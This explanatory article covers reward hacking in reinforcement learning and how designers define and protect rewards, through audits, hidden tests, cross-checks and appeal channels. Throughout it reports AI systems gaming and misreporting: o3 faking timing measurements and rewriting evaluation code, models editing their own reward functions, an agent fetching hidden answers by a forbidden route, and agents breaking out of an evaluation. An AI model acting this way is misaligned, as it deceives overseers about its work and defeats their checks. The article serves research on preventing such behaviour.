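# Rewarding Records or Rewarding Outcomes: How to Define a Reward That a Learning System Cannot Fake

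## What a reward can be defined on: records and outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that was followed by a high reward. The acting system is the agent, everything it acts on is its environment, and its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes each step as follows: the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and then observes the next state and a reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for moving the mug towards the sink and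 negative reward for breaking it, and nobody has to program the arm movements. Reinforcement learning has produced agents that beat top professionals at board games and video games, and developers also use it to teach language models mathematics and programming.

In the mug example, a computer program calculates the reward from a camera image, a sensor reading or a log, because it has no direct access to the kitchen. The reward therefore depends on evidence about the mug, even though the designer cares about the mug itself. This difference hardly matters as long as the evidence is accurate, but it matters a good deal once the agent's own actions can change the evidence, because the agent can then earn a high reward without moving the mug.

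### From outcome to reward

The outcome is the state of the world that the designer wants, such as a working program. The record is the measurement, report or log that stands for the outcome. The scorer is the program, model or person that turns the record into a number, which is the reward.

The training of coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, involves all four. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, places the agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), where it issues shell commands. When the agent finishes, the training software copies tests into the sandbox, runs them on the final state of the files, and returns 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise. The outcome is software that meets the task description, the record is the list of test results, and the scorer is a one-line rule.

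The tests often come from earlier human work. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, takes its tests from pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to public projects. An automated pipeline separates each change into the repair and its accompanying tests, and accepts the tests only if they fail on the program before the repair and pass after it. This check shows that the tests can distinguish one broken version from one repaired version, but not that they match the task as written. Some tests examined functions unrelated to the task description, and some required the output to reproduce a typing error in the original code.

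In a board game, a designer can reward the outcome more or less directly because the rules define winning. Most tasks have no such rules. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) note that a developer can check whether a function passes some test cases but not whether it will always behave as intended, and that a website can log how long people stay but not how satisfied they are. The Qwen Team argues that every check is only a proxy for what someone wants, partly because people often can't state fully what they want until a counterexample shows what they left out.

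*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The reward process, the paper's term for what lies between the two, consists of a scoring function, a mechanism that collects the function's inputs and sometimes a channel through which the user can update the function. These are all physical devices or running programs, so a capable enough agent may be able to affect any of them.

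### Four ways the chain fails

Honest measurement error occurs when a record misrepresents the outcome even though nobody interfered with it. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, includes an issue about missing values in a curve-fitting function of the Python library seaborn. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the test for this issue covers only the case where both input variables have missing values, and an incorrect fix passes it.

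Errors of this sort are common enough to matter. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies of SWE-bench. In one, 12.75% of the patches (proposed repairs) were incorrect but passed; in the other, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests, and the new versions rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, roughly a fifth, by the count in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Some of those rejections were probably wrong, because a test that follows the original programmer's solution too closely can fail a correct patch that solves the problem another way. *SWE-ABS* reports finding new tests with this fault in 53 of 500 tasks and revising or removing them before the main evaluation.

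A learning system games a reward when it produces an accurate record without achieving the intended outcome. The standard example is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and averaged 20% more points than human players without completing the course. The score correctly counted the targets the agent hit, so the mistake was choosing to reward the score.

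Designers often choose such records despite knowing the risks. Success in the dungeon game NetHack is so rare that rewarding it alone gives an agent nothing to learn from, so developers commonly reward the game score. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

Input tampering makes the record false, so the scoring rule, though unchanged, works on wrong information. In one robotics experiment, people watched through a single camera and judged whether a robotic hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand so that it only appeared to hold the object. Language models have done this too. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. The model tampered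 with how running time was measured, which made its program appear almost infinitely fast.

The gap between record and outcome is easiest to see when researchers keep a second, hidden score. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small simulated worlds, including a garden where the observed reward depends on how many tomatoes appear watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one, which counts the tomatoes that had water. The prompts withheld the aim of the task, so the result illustrates how a false record can earn a high reward but is little evidence of what the model was trying to do.

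Rule tampering changes the scoring rule or its output. In another of METR's cases, o3 altered the evaluation code to return a perfect score for any answer. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, though in fewer than 1% of trials.

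Coding agents have unusual opportunities for both kinds of tampering, since their work and its measurement happen on the same computer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training such agents, recommends filtering the agent's commands, partly to stop it from earning reward by sabotaging the test setup. Whether an edited test file is a false input or a changed rule depends on what one counts as part of the scorer. Everitt and colleagues accept that their own definitions depend on a similar choice, since nothing in the environment marks one part of it as the reward function and somebody has to designate it.

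Reward hacking is the umbrella term for gaming and both kinds of tampering, but authors use the terms differently. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a kind of gaming, while Roger and colleagues call it measurement tampering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploits that a model learns during training, and "specification gaming" for similar behaviour in deployment. METR calls any cheating on a task "reward hacking", but notes that because a model receives no reward during an evaluation, cheating there is evidence of what it learned earlier.

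Honest error and reward hacking can produce identical scores. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) isolates the difference in a small case where an agent must reconcile six orders against delivery records. The visible score is the fraction of orders on the agent's list that it has marked complete. In one scripted run, the agent works through all six orders, gets three wrong and marks all six complete. In another, it reconciles only three but marks all six complete, which falsifies the record. In a third, it reconciles three and removes the other three from the list, which is closer to gaming because the final report is literally true, but of a smaller job. Each run ends with a visible score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5.

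To tell the runs apart, Kezendirane undoes only the suspect step and recalculates the score. Clearing the unsupported marks, or restoring the missing orders, lowers the score to 0.5. The run with honest mistakes has nothing to undo, so its score stays at 1.0. The runs differ in their history, which the score does not include. That history shows what the agent did, but not whether it took a shortcut deliberately or was confused.

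### Three definitions of reward

Write Y for the outcome and M for the record. A designer can then define reward in at least three ways:

- Record-based reward is f(M), the scoring rule f applied to whatever the record shows.
- Outcome-based reward is u(Y), a value u that depends on what actually happened, whatever the record shows.
- Genuine-record reward is f(M) × G, where G is 1 if the record arose through the authorised process and 0 otherwise. The formula is this reference's own notation and not a standard one.

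Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for a passing test report and 0 for anything else, minus a penalty for effort, such as computing time. Honest work has a penalty of 0.3 and produces a working program with probability 0.6, and the tests correctly show whether the program works. Faking a report has a penalty of 0.1 and produces no working program, and the scorer accepts the fake with probability 0.95. Outcome-based reward, with the same penalties, gives 1 for a working program and 0 otherwise. The expected reward after penalties is as follows.

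| Definition | Honest work | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Record-based, f(M) | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.30 | 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 |
| Outcome-based, u(Y) | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.30 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.10 |
| Genuine-record, f(M) × G | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.30 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.10 |

Record-based reward gives almost three times as much for falsifying as for honest work. Greater programming skill would not reverse the order, because an agent whose honest work always succeeded would earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.70, still less than the 0.85 for falsifying. At the original success rate, honest work earns more only if the scorer accepts fewer than 40% of false reports, or if producing one reduces the agent's net reward by more than 0.65. This arithmetic shows which behaviour earns more, but not which one training will produce, since trial and error can reinforce only what the agent has tried.

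Outcome-based and genuine-record reward agree in this example because the tests are accurate, but they differ when tests give wrong results without being tampered with. If the tests wrongly pass one in ten broken programs, honest work ends in a genuine passing report with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. After deductions, the average reward is 0.34 under the genuine-record definition and still 0.30 under the outcome-based one. The extra 0.04 comes from cases where the agent worked honestly but delivered a broken program. The definitions compare as follows in each case, before deductions.

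| What happened | f(M) | u(Y) | f(M) × G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working program, genuine pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken program, genuine pass (weak test) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Working program, genuine fail (over-strict test) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken program, falsified pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Working program, falsified pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Genuine-record reward therefore leaves the risk of a bad test with the designer, while outcome-based reward, in theory, removes that risk for both parties. Under genuine-record reward, the designer also bears the risk of gaming. The CoastRunners boat collected its points through ordinary play, so G is 1 and the boat receives full reward for a race it never finished. Rule tampering differs from gaming because the number that reaches the agent comes from some rule other than f. If f means the rule that the designer installed, rewarding the agent with that number is a mistake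 even under record-based reward.

Cases like the one in the last row of the table do occur. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of cheating in agent evaluations, describes a task that asked an agent to work out which telecom records belonged to the same entity. The agent obtained the hidden answers by a prohibited route and submitted a correct result, and the evaluation gave it the full reward of 1.00. Under outcome-based reward, the agent earns the reward if the outcome is defined as a correct file. Under genuine-record reward, the result depends on which process the designer authorised. The tests ran as they should, so the agent earns the reward if the designer authorised only the running of the tests, but not if the designer also authorised a particular way of doing the work. *The Verification Horizon* similarly observes that tests examine only the final state of the code and cannot establish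 whether it came from legitimate work. G is therefore only as definite as the designer's description of the process, and someone has to write that description before a dispute arises.

A scorer has access to neither Y nor G, so any reward it assigns must be a function of some record, perhaps a longer one that includes logs and audits. The other two definitions therefore can't be computed directly, but they still change what counts as a mistake. Under record-based reward, an agent whose false report is accepted has earned its reward of 1, and the only mistake is the designer's choice of f. Under either alternative, the scorer has made an error, which gives the designer a reason to investigate it, revoke the reward or keep the episode out of further training. When the record alone leaves the matter in doubt, the choice of definition also determines what the designer should try to estimate,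 either whether the program works or whether the report is genuine.

### Four views and three questions

Designers hold four different views on what to do when a system can falsify its record. The first is to keep rewarding the record and to protect it, which in the coding example means making false reports less likely to be accepted or harder to produce. The second is to define the reward over the outcome itself, so that a false record does not increase the reward the agent is maximising. Everitt and colleagues supply a formal model of this approach. The third, familiar from contract law, is that a falsified record does not count. For example, a farmer who covers a rain gauge has not met the condition for a drought payment, whatever the gauge shows. The fourth is to assume that some false records will get through and to reduce what the agent gains from each one until honest work is the better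 option.

These views differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether training on records produces a system that pursues the record or one that pursues the outcome the record usually indicates. If it mostly produces systems that pursue the outcome, record-based reward with modest protection may be good enough, and few systems will look for the opportunity shown by the 0.85 in the table. The second is how often current AI agents pass a check without doing the work, which affects how much protection is justified and helps show whether existing defences work. The third is whether anyone can tell a false record from a true one. Genuine-record reward requires an estimate of G in every doubtful case, and penalising the right agent for falsifying requires the same estimate.

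## First view: pay on the record and protect it

A scorer can use only records, so designers who prefer to reward outcomes or genuine records still reward records in practice, although longer and more expensive ones. If a trainer hires an inspector to find out whether a program works, the inspector's finding is another record. Supporters of the first view conclude that the practical task is to make records hard to falsify.

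The protection doesn't have to be perfect. In the coding example, it only has to lower the reward for a false report from 0.85 to below the 0.30 that honest work earns. Some training experiments also suggest that models are slow to find the false report. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many versions of reinforcement learning with exploitable scorers. Models learned to exploit them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. A small research group could afford these runs, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

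### Keeping the scorer and the tests away from the agent

The simplest safeguard is to put the scorer where the agent can't edit it. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this on tasks where a language model edits the training code of a small machine-learning model to raise that model's score on test data. A scripted attacker tried both to alter the scoring code and to read the test data during training. When the scoring code came from a clean copy outside the agent's workspace, altering it never raised the score, but the attacker could still read the test data every time. When the researchers blocked access to the data but left the scoring code editable, the attacker couldn't read the data but always managed to alter the score. Both attacks failed only when the researchers used the two protections together.

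Reading the test data is a form of gaming that guarding the scorer does not prevent. The scorer still counts right answers correctly, but the trained model has already seen the questions. In the study's unscripted runs, two small language models changed the scoring file in half of the episodes and never read the test data. Any change to that file counted as an attempt at gaming, whatever its purpose. Locking the scorer lengthened the median episode in these runs by 25% to 31%.

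Locking the record protects it only while the system cannot get past the boundary around it. Atinafu and Cohen do not test attacks on the operating system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Hiding the tests is another way to protect the record, because an agent can't write code to fit a test it has never seen. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. Hiding the tests reduced such passes almost to zero, but also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores, though some models found ways to pass without editing the tests.

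Visible tests help honest work too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents that build on earlier code, two models scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher when they could see tests from earlier requests. The models could use the tests to notice when they had broken an existing feature, and to learn names and conventions that later requests relied on. The tests were visible because the first version of the experiment graded the work inside the agent's container and saved the resulting files, tests included. The second version copied the agent's files before any hidden test entered the container, graded the copy and then deleted it.

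*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests to estimate how much visible tests miss. Its 30 tasks ranged from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, and giving agents more steps did not reliably close it.

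Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. In *SpecBench* the weaker models had the larger gaps, as we would expect if some of their failures came from an inability to make the features work together rather than from hacking. The distinction matters to a trainer who wants to fine the agent, but not to one who only withholds the reward, since the program is broken either way. Hidden tests add little to the decision to fine. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that they improved detection only slightly over using a language model to judge the agent's work.

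Hidden tests also gradually leak information through the reward during training. The agent never reads them, but every reward depends on what they check, so over thousands of episodes a policy can adapt to a fixed set of tests.

### Why one measurement is not enough

Another safeguard is to measure the same thing several times, using methods that the agent can't falsify together. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out when this helps in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state s that the agent can visit has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent instead receives the observed reward C(s, R(s)), where the corruption function C can change the true reward differently in each state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the observed reward is 1 whatever the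 true reward is.

The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The paper calls this a "No Free Lunch" theorem.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function first turns that value back into R(s) and then distorts it as in the original world. The agent therefore observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. Since the two true rewards of any state add up to 1, the agent's total true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t, so the better it does in one world, the worse it does in the other. The robot may likewise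 suspect the shower's high reward, but it has no more reason to trust the reward it observes for baking cakes.

Limiting the corruption does not ensure that the agent does well. Everitt and colleagues describe environments in which only a few states are corrupt, many states have high true reward and the agent can move freely between states. In the worst case, an agent that maximises observed reward still does almost as badly as possible, and so does an agent designed to maximise true reward that treats observed reward only as evidence about it. Both can fail because an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state has a falsely high observed reward, no observation made elsewhere can contradict it.

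Cross-checking removes this obstacle. Suppose two states, A and B, each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of these states corrupts what the agent observes there.

| What the agent can observe | While in A | While in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the state it is in | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both states, from either one | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |

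In the first row, either observation could be the false one. In the second, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible. If the two sets of observations had disagreed, the agent would have needed a third. More generally, when at most k states are corrupt, an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k different states. In the latter case, most of the observations must be right. A supervisor who evaluates the robot's behaviour back in the laboratory provides a safe state. Decoupled approval relies on a similar separation, because the supervisor judges an action other than the one the agent takes.

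The result depends on the limit k. If every state can be corrupt in a consistent way, cross-checking fails as well. The model also assumes that the agent's actions cannot change the corruption function, and the paper leaves open the case where they can, which is the usual one for coding agents. Five logs on a computer that the agent controls may amount to a single measurement, because one intrusion can falsify them all.

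The coding example illustrates how much independence between checks helps. Suppose the agent must get a false report past several checks, each of which accepts it with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If a single forgery works for all of them and reduces the agent's net reward by 0.1, the trainer needs 18 checks before honest work yields a higher net reward. If each check requires a separate forgery, and each forgery reduces the net reward by a further 0.1, five checks are enough. If all the checks make the same mistakes and one forgery fools them all, no number of checks is enough.

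Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit for language models trained on automatic checks. Their checker accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The training data consist of prompts, answers and the checker's verdicts, and would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. A monitor that has only these data therefore raises the alarm as often when there are no errors as when there are many. An adjustment to training computed from the same data also cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The proof assumes that the monitor has no independent information about what a correct answer looks like. A programmer who reads the code has some of this information, which the checker's verdicts do not provide.

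### How often to audit

An audit buys such evidence for some of the reports. Suppose the trainer audits each report with probability q, and an audit always exposes a false one. An exposed report earns nothing and costs the agent a fine F. Falsifying then pays, on average,

0.95(1 − q) − 0.1 − qF.

The agent now collects the reward only if no audit takes place and the scorer accepts the report. Honest work still yields 0.30, so it is the better choice when q is greater than 0.55 / (0.95 + F). If the trainer voids exposed reports but imposes no fine, F is 0 and the trainer must audit at least 58% of reports. A fine of 1, equal to the reward for a passing report, lowers this to 28%, and a fine of 5 lowers it to about 9%.

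These rates rise quickly when the assumptions weaken. If audits expose only half of the false reports they examine, the trainer has to audit 56% of reports when the fine is 1, and voiding alone fails even if the trainer audits every report. The rates also rise when the task is impossible, because the best honest choice is then to give up and earn 0. To make giving up more attractive than falsifying, the trainer has to audit about 90% of reports without a fine, or 44% with a fine of 1.

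The formula compares two fixed choices, whereas training changes a policy gradually. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits in real training runs. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the main experiment, a small language model solved programming problems, and a quick check accepted some answers that failed the full set of tests. These hacks made up about a quarter of all answers at the start. The researchers ran the full tests on a third of the accepted answers and scored each hack they found as far below a failure as a pass is above it, which corresponds to F = 1.

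Auditing accepted answers at random did not work. Over the last 10 of 40 training steps, 46% to 56% of answers were hacks, compared with 53% in a run without audits. The researchers then audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest accepted answers. Hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps, with roughly half as many audits. An undetected hack stands out most in a group where few other answers pass, so training reinforces it most strongly there, and an audit there helps most.

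Voiding was much weaker than fining because of an effect the formula leaves out. When all the accepted answers in a group are hacks, voiding them gives every answer in the group the same score as a failure, so the model learns nothing from the group. A fine scores the hack below a failure, so training pushes the model away from it. When the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, hacks made up 46% of answers late in training with voiding and 0.04% with the fine. In three later runs, voiding every accepted hack still left between 1% and 21%. Auditing 20% of accepted answers was enough for the fine to work, but auditing 10% was not.

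Random audits can work if the trainer uses their findings differently. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a very small model had to replace a sequence of digits, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of accepted answers and adjusted each training step to make the exposed errors less likely while preserving the rise in the acceptance rate. With this correction, 95.2% of answers were correct. Both studies relied on a strong check that was reliable and easy to run. Li and colleagues warn that a strong check that misses some errors would push the model towards those errors.

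### Millidge's objection

In August 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that protecting records piece by piece will eventually fail, because designers find and close loopholes by hand while the optimisation that searches for new ones grows stronger every year. Longer and more complex tasks also give the agent more ways to produce a false record, he argued. In *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025), Millidge had argued that complicated, idiosyncratic hacks should become rarer as models grow, because neural networks favour simple strategies. By 2026 he thought that the leading models had instead learned simple hacks that work across many tasks, and that the same preference for simplicity would strengthen these hacks.

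The evidence that cheating steadily worsens as models become more capable is mixed. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more on the larger software tasks, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The stronger models in *SpecBench* had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. Greater capability clearly gives a model more ways to cheat, but how often it cheats seems to depend on its training as well.

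More fundamentally, Millidge argues that the scorer is always an approximation and that the agent has an advantage in information. It can try as many strategies as the computing budget allows and get a score for each, while the people who know what they wanted can label only a limited number of cases. He still thinks current practice is far from the limit this imposes and that better institutions around the scorer could help a good deal.

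One of Millidge's proposals is to keep training the reward model, a scorer that has learned from examples of good and bad work, against the agent as the agent improves. The reward model would generate new tests aimed at suspected weaknesses and draw on an archive of past hacks that the agent can't see. Using several reward models with different training histories would make shared blind spots less likely. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) develops a related method that looks for signs of exploitation in the reward model's internal representations during training.

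An adversarial scorer may fail honest work because of far-fetched readings of the instructions, or it and the agent may settle on tests that look sensible but miss part of the task. Image generators trained against an adversary have real photographs as a reference for both sides, but there is often no such reference for whether a piece of work is a hack. Millidge expects the approach to work for a while and then fail under enough optimisation, because the scorer still depends on a limited supply of human judgements.

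A different response is to optimise less hard. Everitt and colleagues studied an agent that picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of seeking the highest. In a small grid with four good squares and one whose high reward was false, a standard learner averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.01 in true reward. With the best of three thresholds, the randomising agent averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.77 in true reward. This approach does well only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and Millidge notes that developers have not taken up such methods.

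### A right to appeal

Millidge's other main proposal starts from the Hugging Face break-in. By his account, the agents had a task whose necessary files were missing and no way to report it. He would let an agent suspend a task and appeal by arguing that the task is impossible or ambiguous, or that the scorer is wrong. The appeal must contain either evidence that someone else can check, such as proof that a file is missing, or a precise question whose answer would let the work continue. A separate judge rules on the appeal and passes hard cases to more expensive judges, with a human at the end of the chain. If the task proves impossible, the trainer resets the episode. In the audit arithmetic, appealing gives the agent an honest alternative to giving up. As the value of appealing approaches 0.30, the necessary audit rate falls toward 58% or 28%.

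Agents might abuse this right by inventing defects to escape difficult tasks, or might mistake difficulty for impossibility. To discourage false claims, Millidge would require agents to state the probability p that each appeal will succeed, and would score that forecast separately from the task. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, gives a penalty of (p − x)², where x is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent minimizes its expected penalty by stating its honest estimate. For example, if it believes an appeal has a 10% chance of success, its expected penalty is 0.09 if it states 10% and 0.73 if it states 90%.

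This discourages exaggeration more than it discourages appeals. An appeal with a 1% chance of success, stated as 1%, carries an expected penalty of only about 0.01 and could still reverse a bad result. The requirement of checkable evidence has to stop most of these appeals. A trainer could also refuse to hear any appeal with a stated probability below 50%, which would raise the expected penalty for the same appeal to at least 0.25.

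The opposite danger is that agents stop appealing, since an agent that never appeals is never penalised. Millidge suggests that the trainer interrupt at random moments, demand a forecast for an appeal the agent has not made, and penalise the agent if it gives a high probability. The trainer could also plant tasks known to be impossible and penalise agents that fail to object. Agents might learn to recognise these tasks, so he would keep the random interruptions as well. He would also have one judge rule before and after reading an appeal, and a higher judge compare the two rulings, to guard against appeals that are persuasive but wrong. Even with these measures, the forecasts become accurate predictions of what the judges will decide, including their mistakes, rather than of what is true.

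Early tests of simple reporting channels are encouraging. Zhong and colleagues told models that they could stop and flag a faulty task for a human. GPT-5 then cheated on 9% of impossible software tasks instead of 54%, and o3 on 12% instead of 49%, but the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports that reporting tools combined with explicit rules against hacking reduced hacking and revealed more defects. These experiments used models that had already finished training, so they don't show what would happen if training rewarded successful appeals, which is when models would gain from abusing the channel.

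Millidge would add a confession after each task, in which the agent reports any hacks it used and earns a separate reward for accuracy. The trainer must keep that reward from reinforcing the earlier work, or the agent would learn to cheat to have something to confess. A higher judge investigates when the confession and the scorer disagree, and audits a small random sample of cases where neither reports a problem. The arrangement still depends on the higher judge, which can also make mistakes. Millidge accepts this and aims only to make cheating much harder than doing the task properly.

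## Second view: define the reward over the outcome itself

Supporters of the second view would change what the agent maximises instead of guarding the record. In the coding example, an agent whose objective is a working program loses 0.10 by falsifying a report, instead of gaining 0.85. But they have to explain how an agent could maximise something that neither it nor the scorer can observe directly. The main proposals come from mathematical work on idealised agents, most of it older than today's coding agents.

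### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied agents that can control their own inputs. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which applies that program to whatever the world sends back before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any way an agent could falsify its own inputs, such as covering a sensor or rewriting a log.

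Their reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Whether it does so depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Suppose it assigns this a probability of p and, if the box exists, expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is then worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if we assume a perfect reward whenever there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects 0.30 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 59% sure that the box exists, and an agent that expects 0.90 will do so by 91%. An agent that is better at the honest task needs more evidence before it uses the box, but it gets that evidence by exploring.

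Other objectives defined on observations fail in similar ways. An agent whose goal is to see a certain sequence of observations writes that sequence itself. An agent that earns utility (the numerical value it maximises) by predicting its next input gives itself predictable inputs. Ring and Orseau found one exception, an agent that values observations for ruling out hypotheses about the world. It avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing about the world from output it wrote itself. This is of limited help to a designer who wants a program or a clean kitchen. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments rather than full proofs.

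An agent that has secured its reward with a delusion box would not necessarily be harmless. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent behaved, in a simplified case, exactly like an agent whose only goal was to keep its code intact. This was because losing that code was the only remaining threat to its constant reward of 1.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an alternative to maximising reward. A reward maximiser tries to bring about futures with high rewards, so it may gain by influencing whatever assigns them. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser instead uses its own utility function to evaluate the histories of actions and observations it predicts. It gains nothing by rewriting that function, because it evaluates the plan to do so using its current function. However, the function's inputs may still be open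 to tampering. If the function depends only on observations, as it does for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, false observations score as well as true ones. To avoid this, the utility function has to assign value to the state of the world behind the observations.

### Computing reward from a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. Since it usually can't be certain of that state, it takes an average over the possibilities:

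u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the model that best explains it, and z is one possible course of hidden events. The sum runs over all z.

Suppose a coding agent believes that its program has a 60% chance of working, and its utility is 1 if the program works and 0 otherwise. A genuine pass on accurate tests raises the expected utility from 0.6 to 1. A report that the agent wrote itself leaves it at 0.6, because the history includes the act of writing the report, so under the agent's model the report is not evidence that the program works. Hibbard's agent differs from Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent because its history includes actions, whereas the goal-seeking agent's utility depends on observations alone.

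Hibbard worked through a small example with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, but there is a 1% chance that this result is flipped. The agent receives readings of s and v, and earns a reward of 1 at each step if it guesses r correctly. It can also switch on a delusion box and replace both readings with values of its choice.

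With the box off, the agent can work out r from the value of s it saw one step earlier. If it turns the box on, it has to extrapolate from its last genuine readings, and the 1% surprises accumulate until its guesses are little better than a coin toss. Inventing pleasant readings doesn't compensate, because the utility depends on r. Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the correct model will leave the box off.

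The proof depends on the 1%, because in a perfectly predictable world an agent with an accurate model would not need observations, and so would have no reason to prefer real readings to invented ones. Hibbard points this out and acknowledges that the paper offers examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

A larger difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the designer can only supply a description and rely on the agent to match it to something in the model. In the small example, the description is "the variable that neither reading shows", and exactly one variable fits. In Hibbard's more realistic example, the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent must find both the man and his health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

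Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepted that the method needs an accurate model but argued that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair reply about errors that lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't cover an agent that predicts everything correctly and still matches the description of the outcome to the wrong part of its model, such as John Smith's medical records instead of his health.

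### When an agent can gain by tampering

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues looked for a more general way to tell which agents have a reason to tamper. They used causal influence diagrams, which show decisions as squares, rewards as diamonds and everything else that can vary as circles. Solid arrows represent causal influence, and dotted arrows show what information is available for each decision. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. It can have such a goal only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through the event, to a reward.

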